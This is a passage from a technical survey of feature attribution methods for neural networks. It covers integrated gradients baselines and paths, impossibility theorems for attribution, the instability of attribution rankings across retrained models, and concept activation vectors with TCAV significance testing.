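The average is over baselines x′ from D and values of α between 0 and 1. In practice, the computer estimates it by drawing one baseline and one α at random, computing the gradient, and repeating this a few hundred times. The attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. A black pixel can now receive a nonzero attribution, because most photographs are not black at that spot.

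With averaging, the analyst still has to choose and defend a distribution of baselines, D, instead of a single baseline. For the product at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 3) gives attributions of 6 and 0, and (2, 0) gives 0 and 6. If D contains the two equally often, the expected gradients attributions are 3 and 3. If (0, 3) is three times as common as (2, 0), they are 4.5 and 1.5.

The evidence that expected gradients does better is mixed. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured the drop in score. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favors a baseline that matches how it removes pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023)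 argues that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on a ResNet-50 image classifier and found that expected gradients had little advantage on photographs. In a test that removes and restores pixels, expected gradients scored 0.085 and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline scored 0.080. With either method, about half of the positive attribution fell on the labelled object. On tabular data about bicycle rentals, small changes to the input altered the expected gradients about six times as much as the integrated gradients, perhaps because random sampling adds noise.

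### What happens between the baseline and the input

Even with a sensible baseline, integrated gradients depends on how the network behaves at the points between the baseline and the input. A photograph at 5% brightness is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so training does little to determine the network's behaviour there. Yet such points can contribute much of the attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the class score along the path and found that it rose quickly at low brightness and then flattened, so the large gradients were concentrated near the baseline. Murphy and Shrestha averaged over 100 photographs and also found that most of the attribution accumulated early, while the path was still far from the image.

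Murphy and Shrestha also built an example that makes the effect easy to see. Their function of two features is flat except for one localised bump. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (1, 1). They moved the bump around a circle centred on the baseline. The bump was always far from the input, yet the attributions changed sharply when it crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input. They call such effects shadows, because structure near the baseline affects the attributions of every input behind it.

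A related complaint is that the saliency maps are speckled with noise. Gradients in a deep network fluctuate sharply from one point to the next, and the integral adds up these fluctuations along with the signal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, attribute this to the straight-line path, because it brings in fine texture, to which networks are very sensitive, at the same rate as broad shapes.

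### Changing the path

Two older methods are still standard comparisons. Blur IG (2020) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, so it changes the baseline as well as the path. Guided IG (2021) keeps the usual endpoints, but at each step it moves the features with the smallest gradients, which steers the path away from regions where the output is erratic.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line and average over baselines that lie on it. Starting from a point partway along the line gives the same integral with the earlier stretch cut off. The gradient at α therefore counts only for baselines that come before α, and if the baselines are evenly spread, these are a fraction α of the total. The whole average reduces to the ordinary formula with each gradient multiplied by α, so it costs no more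 to compute:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the product at (2, 3), this gives attributions of 2 and 2. They sum to 4, which is the output, 6, minus the average output along the line, 2.

If the noise at each point is independent of the noise elsewhere, the variance of the attributions falls to a third, because the average of α² is 1/3. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this figure on three simple functions of three variables, with artificial noise in the gradients and 1,000 trials for each, but they did not test a trained network. The lower variance also overstates the benefit, because the weights shrink the signal too. In a linear model, every attribution falls by half, and halving ordinary integrated gradients would cut the variance to a quarter, so path sampling makes the noise larger relative to the signal. Path sampling can help only where the useful gradients lie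 near the input and the noise lies near the baseline.

Spectral integrated gradients, the method of Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses a path that goes from coarse to fine. For each colour, the difference between the photograph and a black baseline is a grid of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits this grid into a sum of simple patterns, ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for. The path adds the largest patterns first, starting each one before the previous one is finished. If the patterns overlap fully, the path adds them all together and becomes the straight line again.

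The detour has a side effect that they do not discuss. In a two-by-two image with brightness 1, 1 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row, the largest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of about 0.45, and adding the second pattern brings it back to 0. A black pixel's brightness can therefore change along the path, so the pixel can receive some credit even from a black baseline. In a way, this fixes the blindness to black pixels, but the credit depends on which patterns the rest of the image contains.

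Kim, Lee and colleagues compared the method with nine others on three sets of photographs and three networks. Their main score subtracts the result of removing important pixels from the result of restoring them, so higher is better. These are the scores on ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
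| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral integrated gradients had the best such score in seven of the nine combinations of data and network, and took only 16% longer than the ordinary method. But Blur IG already gave most of the improvement over the straight line. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the new path is more faithful to the model. In a small trial on text, the method approached ordinary integrated gradients only when the overlap was large, which makes the path nearly straight. The ranking of patterns seems to suit photographs in particular.

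Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces each intermediate image on the path with a distribution of random images. At the start, every pixel varies widely around the average colour. Along the path, the distribution shifts towards the photograph and narrows. The method attributes the change in the network's average output over the distribution to the pixels, and each pixel's share includes the effects of its shifting mean and shrinking spread. Because the early distributions are wide, a single odd region near the start has less influence. In the test with the bump, the shadow became weaker but did not vanish.

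On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Reveal-IG's advantage depended on whether the test used the sign of the attributions. When the test ranked only pixels with positive attributions, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.104 for Guided IG and 0.076 for integrated gradients. When the test ignored signs, Blur IG scored 0.199 and Reveal-IG 0.196. Both tests replaced pixels with blurred ones, which probably helps Blur IG. Reveal-IG's gain therefore comes mainly from distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it.

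Reveal-IG did less well on tabular data. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, beat it on all three datasets in a test of whether positive and negative attributions move the prediction in the right direction. Reveal-IG also took about seven times as long as integrated gradients on photographs, and about a thousand times as long on the bicycle rental data. Its attributions don't satisfy completeness exactly for the photograph itself, because the final cloud still has some width and they sum to a change in average output.

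### Paths between words

The problem is worse for text, because a word can't be scaled down gradually. A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients follows a path between embeddings, for example from all zeros to the embeddings of the actual sentence. The points in between don't match any word, so they never appeared in the model's training. The method gives each number in an embedding its own attribution, and the analyst then combines these into one score per token.

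Zeros remain a common baseline, but some researchers use the embedding of a padding or mask token instead. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested the zero baseline, with 20 steps, on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models predicted the last word of a story passage or of a translation from German, with 1,000 examples of each. For each method, the test replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

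On the story passages with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, integrated gradients scored −0.69 (more negative is better). Gradient times input, which needs only one gradient, scored −1.12, and a random ranking scored −0.23. On the Qwen models, the two gradient methods scored nearly the same. The paper's own methods measure how strongly a small change in each token would move the model's final internal state in a chosen direction. They did significantly better than the best competing method in 10 of 12 comparisons.

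Integrated gradients clearly won one comparison, translation on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. But the test removed tokens by setting them to zero, the same baseline integrated gradients used. When the researchers replaced tokens with padding instead, integrated gradients no longer won.

*Jacobian Scopes* also traces the poor results to the early part of the path. At 1% of the way along, all the embeddings are nearly zero and the model can hardly distinguish the tokens. Much of its attention then falls on the first few tokens, whatever they are, an effect known as an attention sink. The gradients are also large in this part of the path, so they dominate the integral. Halfway along, the largest gradients often belonged to words such as "and". In one example, the token "Columbia" determined the prediction, but integrated gradients gave far too much weight to the opening words.

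This is good evidence against using the zero baseline for such models, but not against every use of integrated gradients on text. The test scored each token by the norm of its attribution vector, which discards the signs and the completeness that distinguish integrated gradients from simpler methods. *GrAInS* (2025), which looks for influential tokens in order to steer a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, both on language models and on models that also take images. That comparison did not include gradient times input, so it does not contradict the finding that gradient times input does as well as integrated gradients or better.

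In language models too, integrated gradients gives zero contribution to any input that equals its baseline. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients inside each layer to measure how much each token contributes to the layer's output at a given position. One of its baselines replaces every token's internal vector with the vector at that position. The token at that position therefore equals its own baseline, so integrated gradients gives it a contribution of zero to the output there, and LIG has to estimate that contribution separately.

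A more thorough solution is to train the model on the baseline. Steerling-8B, the readable language model of Madsen and colleagues, learned to write by filling in masked tokens. Training masked a random share of the tokens in a text, sometimes all of them. The model therefore learned that a mask token means there is no information at that position, and a fully masked text is a familiar input. This solves the problem for the baseline but not for the whole path, since a point between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding still matches no token. It also doesn't help someone who has to explain a model trained in the usual way.

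### A defect, or the question being asked?

Many of these methods are designed to remove dependence on the baseline, which their developers see as a flaw. Other researchers consider it the most useful part of the method, because a prediction needs explaining only in comparison with something. Higgs and colleagues' work on explaining weather and climate models provides useful evidence for both views.

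The best example in favour of choosing one baseline, rather than averaging over several, comes from a 2023 study by Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimated the average global temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With a baseline of 0 °C everywhere, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and they covered the tropics and subtropics broadly. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial climate, and they highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the baseline, they explained a difference of only 0.3 °C and were small everywhere. A climate scientist might want any of these explanations, but averaging the attributions would not provide any of them.

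Higgs and colleagues also trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos defined by three equations. Because the equations are known, they could apply integrated gradients, the plain gradient and gradient times input to the true system and compare the results with the network's attributions. The sizes of the attributions usually agreed well with the reference for the same type of method, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Correlations between methods with an explicit baseline and those with a hidden one were only 0.19 to 0.33. This supports Sarpong and Commey's point that methods disagree largely because of the choices built into them.

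This view also explains some apparent failures. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example in which a ReLU outputs zero along the whole path, so every attribution is zero, and presents this as a weakness of integrated gradients. A similar case is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (0.4, 0.4). Both attributions are zero from the baseline (−1, −1) and −0.5 from the baseline (1, 1). Both answers are correct, because the output at the input is the same as at (−1, −1), which leaves no difference to explain, and 1 lower than at (1, 1).

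The opposing argument is that many baselines do not correspond to any question a person would ask. The Lorenz system never visits the state whose raw coordinates are all zero. The average of many weather maps may be a state the atmosphere could never be in. There is no reason to expect a network trained on realistic weather to respond sensibly to such a map, so the comparison partly measures how the network behaves outside its training data. Higgs and colleagues note that even when both endpoints are real, the line between them can pass through physically meaningless states. They consider it established that integrated gradients evaluates the network on such inputs, but say that nobody has yet measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic models of the Earth.

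Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. When someone knows which comparison they care about, such as 2022 against the pre-industrial climate, the baseline is part of the question, and a method that hides it or averages over many baselines makes the answer harder to interpret. For weather, Higgs and colleagues suggest several meaningful baselines: a daily average for the season, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast. A black image or a row of zero embeddings rarely has such a justification, so the complaint that these baselines are arbitrary is usually fair.

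The path is harder to justify than the baseline. A scientist may want to know why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880, but hardly anyone wants to know what the network would predict for the blends of the two maps along the path. So it is reasonable to look for better paths, as long as the new method keeps the comparison the user asked for. Guided IG does, because it keeps both endpoints. Blur IG instead compares the photograph with a blurred copy of itself, and Reveal-IG compares two averages over random images.

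## What attributions that sum to the output cannot tell

When a model has only one input, completeness settles the whole attribution. Here are three functions of one variable, each explained at x = 1 with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Attribution of x | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5x − x² | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x − x² | 0 | −1 |

For 1.5x − x², the gradient falls from 1.5 at the baseline to −0.5 at the input, averaging 0.5. The first two functions therefore get the same attribution, although a slightly larger x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The third gets an attribution of 0 at a point where its output is falling steeply. Every complete method has this limitation, because it has to return f(1) − f(0).

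The difference matters to anyone who plans to act on an attribution. Suppose x is the size of a loan and the output is the lender's approval score. Under 1.5x − x², an applicant who took an attribution of +0.5 as a reason to ask for a little more would lower their score.

The problem remains when a model has extra inputs that it ignores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers a model with many features whose output depends on only one. A complete method that assigns zero to the ignored features must assign the whole difference in output to the remaining one. SHAP and integrated gradients with the same baseline therefore give identical attributions for all three functions, and a user who ran both as a cross-check would learn nothing about the slopes.

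Some evidence suggests that agreement between attribution methods is a poor check in practice too. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to the internal features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It then changed those features directly and measured the effects. The methods' agreement with one another did not track their agreement with the measured effects.

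### From three curves to a theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general result. (Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is one of the authors.) Their theorem concerns a user who sees the attribution for one prediction and must choose between two statements about the model near that input, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the output" and "raising it slightly lowers the output". In the worst case the user can do no better than guess, provided that three premises hold:

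1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both; the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete.
2. The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined at kinks. ReLU networks compute functions of this kind.

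Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test, who reads the attribution and says whether the output is "rising" or "falling". The true positive rate is the lowest probability that the user says "rising" across models whose output rises, and the true negative rate is the lowest probability that the user says "falling" across models whose output falls. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "rising" 70% of the time has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a true negative rate of 0.3, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the attribution can achieve a sum above 1.

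The proof needs only two models that look identical to the user. The neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and both models output 1 at x = 1. Inside the neighbourhood, one has a slope of 1 and the other −1, so their outputs at x = 0.9 are 0.9 and 1.1. Between the baseline, x = 0, and x = 0.9, each model's output follows a straight line that starts at 0.5. Both models therefore have the same prediction, the same baseline output and the same attribution, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so whatever rule the user applies, the user must answer "rising" with the same probability, p, for both. That answer is right for the first model and wrong for the second, so the user is right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p.

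The height of 0.5 was arbitrary. Changing it can give either model any attribution, positive or negative, without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. A large attribution is therefore no more reliable a guide to that behaviour than a small one. For a model with several features, one can add up a separate function of this kind for each feature. By linearity, each feature keeps the attribution from its own function. The second premise leaves room between the baseline and the neighbourhood, and the third allows the model to bend there.

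A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. Over a family of simple polynomials, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. The proof puts the lower end at 0.2858 and assumes that the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. The rate depends a good deal on the family. For ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the attribution at x = 1 with a baseline of 0 is a + b and the slope is a + 2b. These have opposite signs only about 10% of the time. The average result shows that failures need not be rare, but it doesn't establish how often to expect them in a trained network.

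### Recourse and spurious features in trained networks

For that, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and gave a simulated user two tasks.

One task was recourse, finding a change that would improve someone's outcome. The user had to say, from the attribution alone, whether to raise or lower a feature. The other task was detecting spurious features. Here an auditor wants to know whether the output near this input responds to a feature that should be irrelevant, like the snow behind the wolves. The natural approach is to use the attribution's sign for recourse and its size for detecting spurious features. The researchers had access to the networks, so they could find the right answers by evaluating the networks around each input.

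Integrated gradients and SHAP often performed close to chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME tended to do better, as expected of methods that focus on the model's behaviour near the input. But they were not reliable either, and in some combinations of dataset and task every method was near chance. Replacing integrated gradients with a plain gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a usable answer. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while both tasks involved changes of a definite size.

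These experiments are the best answer to the complaint that the theorem relies on contrived functions, because the networks were trained in the ordinary way. However, both tasks were local, which favours local methods. Integrated gradients would have passed by construction if the task had been to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the input features.

### Are trained networks too regular for the theorem?

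The two models in the proof curve exactly where it does the most harm. Ordinary training doesn't aim for that, and one could argue in defence of integrated gradients that real networks are smoother. To make that argument precise, let H be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance, and D the distance from the baseline to the input. By the formula for integrated gradients, a feature's average gradient along the straight line differs from its gradient at the input by at most HD/2. So if the gradient at the input is greater than HD/2 in magnitude, the average gradient must have the same sign. For 1.5x − x², H is 2 and D is 1, so the gradient at the input would need a magnitude greater than 1 to guarantee the right sign. It is −0.5, and the average gradient has the opposite sign.

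Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a broader result of this type for any method that is complete and linear and gives nothing to features the model ignores. Each feature's attribution equals its gradient times its change from the baseline, plus a remainder. To bound the remainder by the model's curvature, they also assume that a small change in the model's outputs changes the attributions only slightly. Integrated gradients does not meet this assumption. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, but at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, it changes the two attributions by +10 and −10. The simpler bound, HD/2, does cover integrated gradients, because the steep curvature of the added sine term makes the bound larger.

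Neither bound is very useful for a real image classifier. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient jumps, which makes H infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the kinks slightly, but as the smoothed network gets closer to the original, its curvature rises and the bound grows without limit.

The appeal to regularity is also somewhat self-defeating, because saturation was the reason for using integrated gradients. If a network were regular enough for the attribution to reveal the local slope, the plain gradient would give that slope in a single backward pass.

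Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They assume that before seeing an explanation, a user knows only the prediction and the general type of model, which many functions fit. In their definition, an explanation is informative if it narrows these functions to a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

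By this standard, a plain gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have the stated slope at the input and do almost anything very close by. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Günther and colleagues then show that gradients become informative when the user knows that the model has small gradients and low curvature, and that SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow. Alternatively, a developer can make an explanation informative by vouching that it holds throughout a region around the input.

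Günther and colleagues go too far in saying that explanations of complex models provide no tangible information at all. The gradient gives the slope at the input, which their definition leaves out because it covers only the complexity of the remaining set of functions, not any particular fact. Their conditions are still useful because they show what a defender of a local explanation has to establish. Günther and colleagues also cite work on images in which networks trained to withstand small disturbances had gradients that people could interpret, while those of ordinary networks were noisy. Some trained networks may well be regular enough for local explanations to be informative, but an analyst would have to measure this for each network.

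### What published replies say

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features instead of single ones, calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a highly non-linear model. It contrasts the theorem with its own result, in which attribution fails on very simple functions that involve a single group of correlated features.

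This objection understates the theorem, because the attribution has the wrong sign even for 1.5x − x², which is one of the simplest non-linear functions. Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend a way forward, which is to define the task and query the model, although *Sum-of-Parts* objects that they offer no clear one. *Sum-of-Parts* is right that the theorem would not surprise anyone who already thought of an attribution as one number that summarises a whole path, but many users do not think of it that way.

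A better objection is that integrated gradients is meant to explain the change in output from the baseline, not the effect of small changes to the input, and that for 1.5x − x² its attribution of 0.5 is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues can accept this. They object to how people use the number, and their main recommendation is to state concretely what the explanation is for before choosing a method. On this reading the two sides hardly disagree, because the theorem rules out inferring the model's behaviour near the input from the attribution but doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

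The theorem starts from methods that already have the properties it lists, and shows what a user cannot learn from them. Later summaries tend to lose the distinction between this limit and a conflict among the properties. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

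### Asking the model directly

A user can learn how a model behaves near an input by running it on nearby inputs. To test whether raising a feature raises the output, the user keeps the other features fixed, evaluates the model at random values slightly above and slightly below the feature's current value, and compares the average outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can solve a well-defined local task with enough repeated evaluations, and report that this simple approach can outperform much more complex attribution methods.

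If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the two true averages differ by 0.1, a standard bound on sampling error guarantees the right answer at least 95% of the time with 300 evaluations for each average. A loan model with a dozen features would then need 7,200 evaluations, which is manageable. An image with 10,000 pixels would need 6 million, whereas integrated gradients covers all the pixels with a few hundred gradients.

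Spurious features are harder to rule out, because doing so requires showing that the output does not respond to them anywhere in the neighbourhood. If the model responds in only 1% of the neighbourhood, 300 random evaluations miss the response about 5% of the time. If it responds in only 0.1%, they miss the response about 75% of the time. A queried input may also be one that never occurs, like the zebra with the grey-painted flank, or a borrower whose income doubles while every figure that depends on income stays the same.

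Even so, querying has a large advantage over a general-purpose attribution because the user can tell when it has worked. The evaluations measure the quantity in question, so more of them bring the estimate closer to its true value, whereas more steps in integrated gradients only bring the result closer to f(1) − f(0).

The same idea can guide the design of new methods. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of a language model's internal components by training directly on an objective the user sets. They give two reasons why the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method. First, the scores only rank the components, so adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the axioms do not constrain them. Second, and more importantly in their view, the method optimises the task itself, as Bilodeau and colleagues called for.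 The second reason is indeed stronger. The first shows only that this proof of failure does not apply, whereas training on the task gives a reason to expect success, provided the objective matches what the user wants to know.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Direct querying describes one trained model. Often, though, people want to learn something about the world, such as which measurement best predicts a disease, and then it matters whether another equally good model would have given the same explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can have all of these properties:

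- It is faithful: if a model's attribution for one feature is larger than for another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- It is stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is total: it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Caraker and colleagues call the last property "complete", but they don't mean that attributions sum to the output. They also use "faithful" in a narrow sense, which requires the ranking to match the model's attributions, whether or not those attributions describe the model accurately.

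To prove this, suppose two lending models are equally good, but the first relies more on income and the second more on the ratio of debt to income. A total ranking must put one of these features first, say income. Because the ranking is stable, it must also put income first for the second model. But the second model's attribution is larger for the debt ratio, so a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction.

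Caraker and colleagues checked the result and some 300 other theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The check confirms that the impossibility result needs only one premise, which they call the Rashomon property. It holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. The argument is short and was unlikely to contain a mistake, so how much the result matters in practice depends on how often the premise holds.

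Unstable rankings are hard to avoid when two features are exactly interchangeable. Swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with their attributions swapped. If the training procedure has no built-in preference between them, each order is equally likely. Real features are seldom interchangeable, and income and the debt ratio certainly are not. In Caraker and colleagues' synthetic data, with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, pairs within a correlated group changed order 16% to 19% of the time, well short of half. Still, they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

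*Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in their random seeds. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on a few parts of the trace. Equally accurate networks can compute different functions, so the differing attributions may correctly describe different models. The result therefore need not conflict with implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with the same outputs should get the same attributions, although the researchers think it does. But it does undermine using one network's attributions to discover which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

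### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH. It trains many models with different random seeds, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values over them, and reports ties where the order is not settled instead of forcing a total ranking. In the synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut the flips to between 3% and 4%.

The number of models needed depends on the pair. Let Δ be the true average gap between two features' attributions, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. To keep the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, one needs about

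M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. If the gap is half as large as its spread, 11 are enough. For two closely related measurements in a breast cancer dataset, perimeter and area, the gap was only 0.15 of the spread, so the formula asks for about 120. With 25 models their order still flipped 29.8% of the time, despite a claim in the same work's summary that 25 or more bring the rate below 1%.

When two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. Two averages will each come close to a tie, but which feature is slightly ahead will be random. The analyst therefore has to decide when a gap is too small to count. Caraker and colleagues use a significance test, treating the features as tied unless the average gap is at least about twice its standard error.

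Averaging over 25 models also changes what the explanation describes, from one model to the training procedure that produced it. Caraker and colleagues present averaging as a safeguard for lenders, who must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons and might name a different one after retraining. But a single deployed model rejected the applicant. If that model relied on income, then income is the accurate reason to give, even if another seed would have led to a different one. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability.

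Caraker and colleagues misstate Bilodeau and colleagues' earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both properties. The two theorems address different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues hold one model fixed and ask what its attributions reveal about the effect of small changes to one input. Caraker and colleagues take the attributions as given and ask whether a ranking built from them survives retraining.

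Averaging attributions over retrained models can reduce the variation due to retraining, but it doesn't make them measure the slope. Suppose every retrained model computed 1.5x − x². With a baseline of 0, the attribution at x = 1 would be 0.5 for every model, so the average over a thousand models would also be 0.5, even though the slope there is −0.5. Querying each model near x = 1 would give the right slope for that model, but the slope could still vary between models. If half of the retrained models computed 0.5x instead, their slope would be 0.5.

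## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A complete attribution does not include the slope of the output at the input. TCAV uses slopes like this, but measures them inside the network, in the direction of a concept. Kim and colleagues wanted people to be able to test any property they can show in example photographs, even one that is not among the network's training labels.

To test whether "striped" matters to the class "zebra", an analyst takes six steps:

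1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activation for each photograph.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.
5. For each photograph labelled "zebra", compute the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves along the CAV. This is the photograph's conceptual sensitivity.
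6. Divide the number of photographs with a positive sensitivity by the number of all zebra photographs. This is the TCAV score.

Write a for the activation, h(a) for the class score that the rest of the network computes from it, and v for the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of photograph x is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. One backward pass gives the gradient ∇h(a), so testing another concept on the same photographs takes little more computation than training another linear classifier.

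Step 3 can use several kinds of classifier. The simplest subtracts averages. If the striped photographs have an average activation of (4, 5) and the random ones (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this method for getting a stable vector with little computation, and cite a measurement that it runs about 46 times faster than the usual classifiers.

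### Four photographs, one score

Take a layer with two units and a class score of h = a₁ × a₂. The gradient is then (a₂, a₁), so with the CAV (0.6, 0.8) the sensitivity is 0.6a₂ + 0.8a₁. Four photographs of the class give:

| Activation | Gradient | Conceptual sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 | no |
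| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 | yes |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This means that a small step along the CAV would raise the class score for three of the four photographs, not that the concept accounts for 75% of anything.

Suppose the three positive sensitivities were a hundred times smaller: 0.02, 0.004 and 0.03. The TCAV score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would fall from 1.1 to about −0.24. TCAV therefore doesn't measure how strongly the class score responds to the concept, and a concept with a negligible effect can get the same TCAV score as one that dominates the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities.

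A sensitivity of exactly zero also counts as "not positive". Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a concept whose sensitivity is zero for every photograph therefore gets a TCAV score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the class score every time. Saturation can cause this. If every photograph in a class had a stripe reading above the toy zebra detector's cap, "striped" would get a TCAV score of 0, even though the detector needs stripes.

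### What the significance test establishes

Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues added a test to filter out meaningless ones. They keep the concept photographs, draw a new random set, retrain the classifier and recompute the TCAV score, typically 500 times. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept is irrelevant. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter because running several tests raises the chance that one passes by luck. In GoogLeNet, the test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer.

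Significance testing of TCAV scores varies a good deal. The usage example on Kim and colleagues' code page uses 2 random experiments, too few for a useful t-test. Their paper divides the significance threshold by only 2 to correct for multiple tests, although it reports many concepts and layers. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for all 150 of its combinations of layer and concept, so at the usual 5% level each result needs a p-value below 0.00033. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets, rather than with an assumed value of 0.5.

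A stricter threshold does not fix the main weakness, which is that the test checks whether a score is stable, not whether the vector represents the intended concept. Suppose that most of the "striped" photographs happen to show animals on grass. The CAV will then point partly towards grass, and the test cannot detect this because the calculation does not use the word "striped". All 500 retrainings use the same concept photographs, so they produce roughly the same vector and similar scores, and the result will count as significant.

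Even an arbitrary set of photographs can pass the significance test at the last layer before the class scores. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph. A given vector therefore has the same sensitivity for the whole class, and its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The scores of many random vectors average 0.5 because about half of them are 0 and half are 1. Any set of photographs that yields a stable vector will have TCAV scores that differ significantly from 0.5 at this layer, whatever the photographs show.

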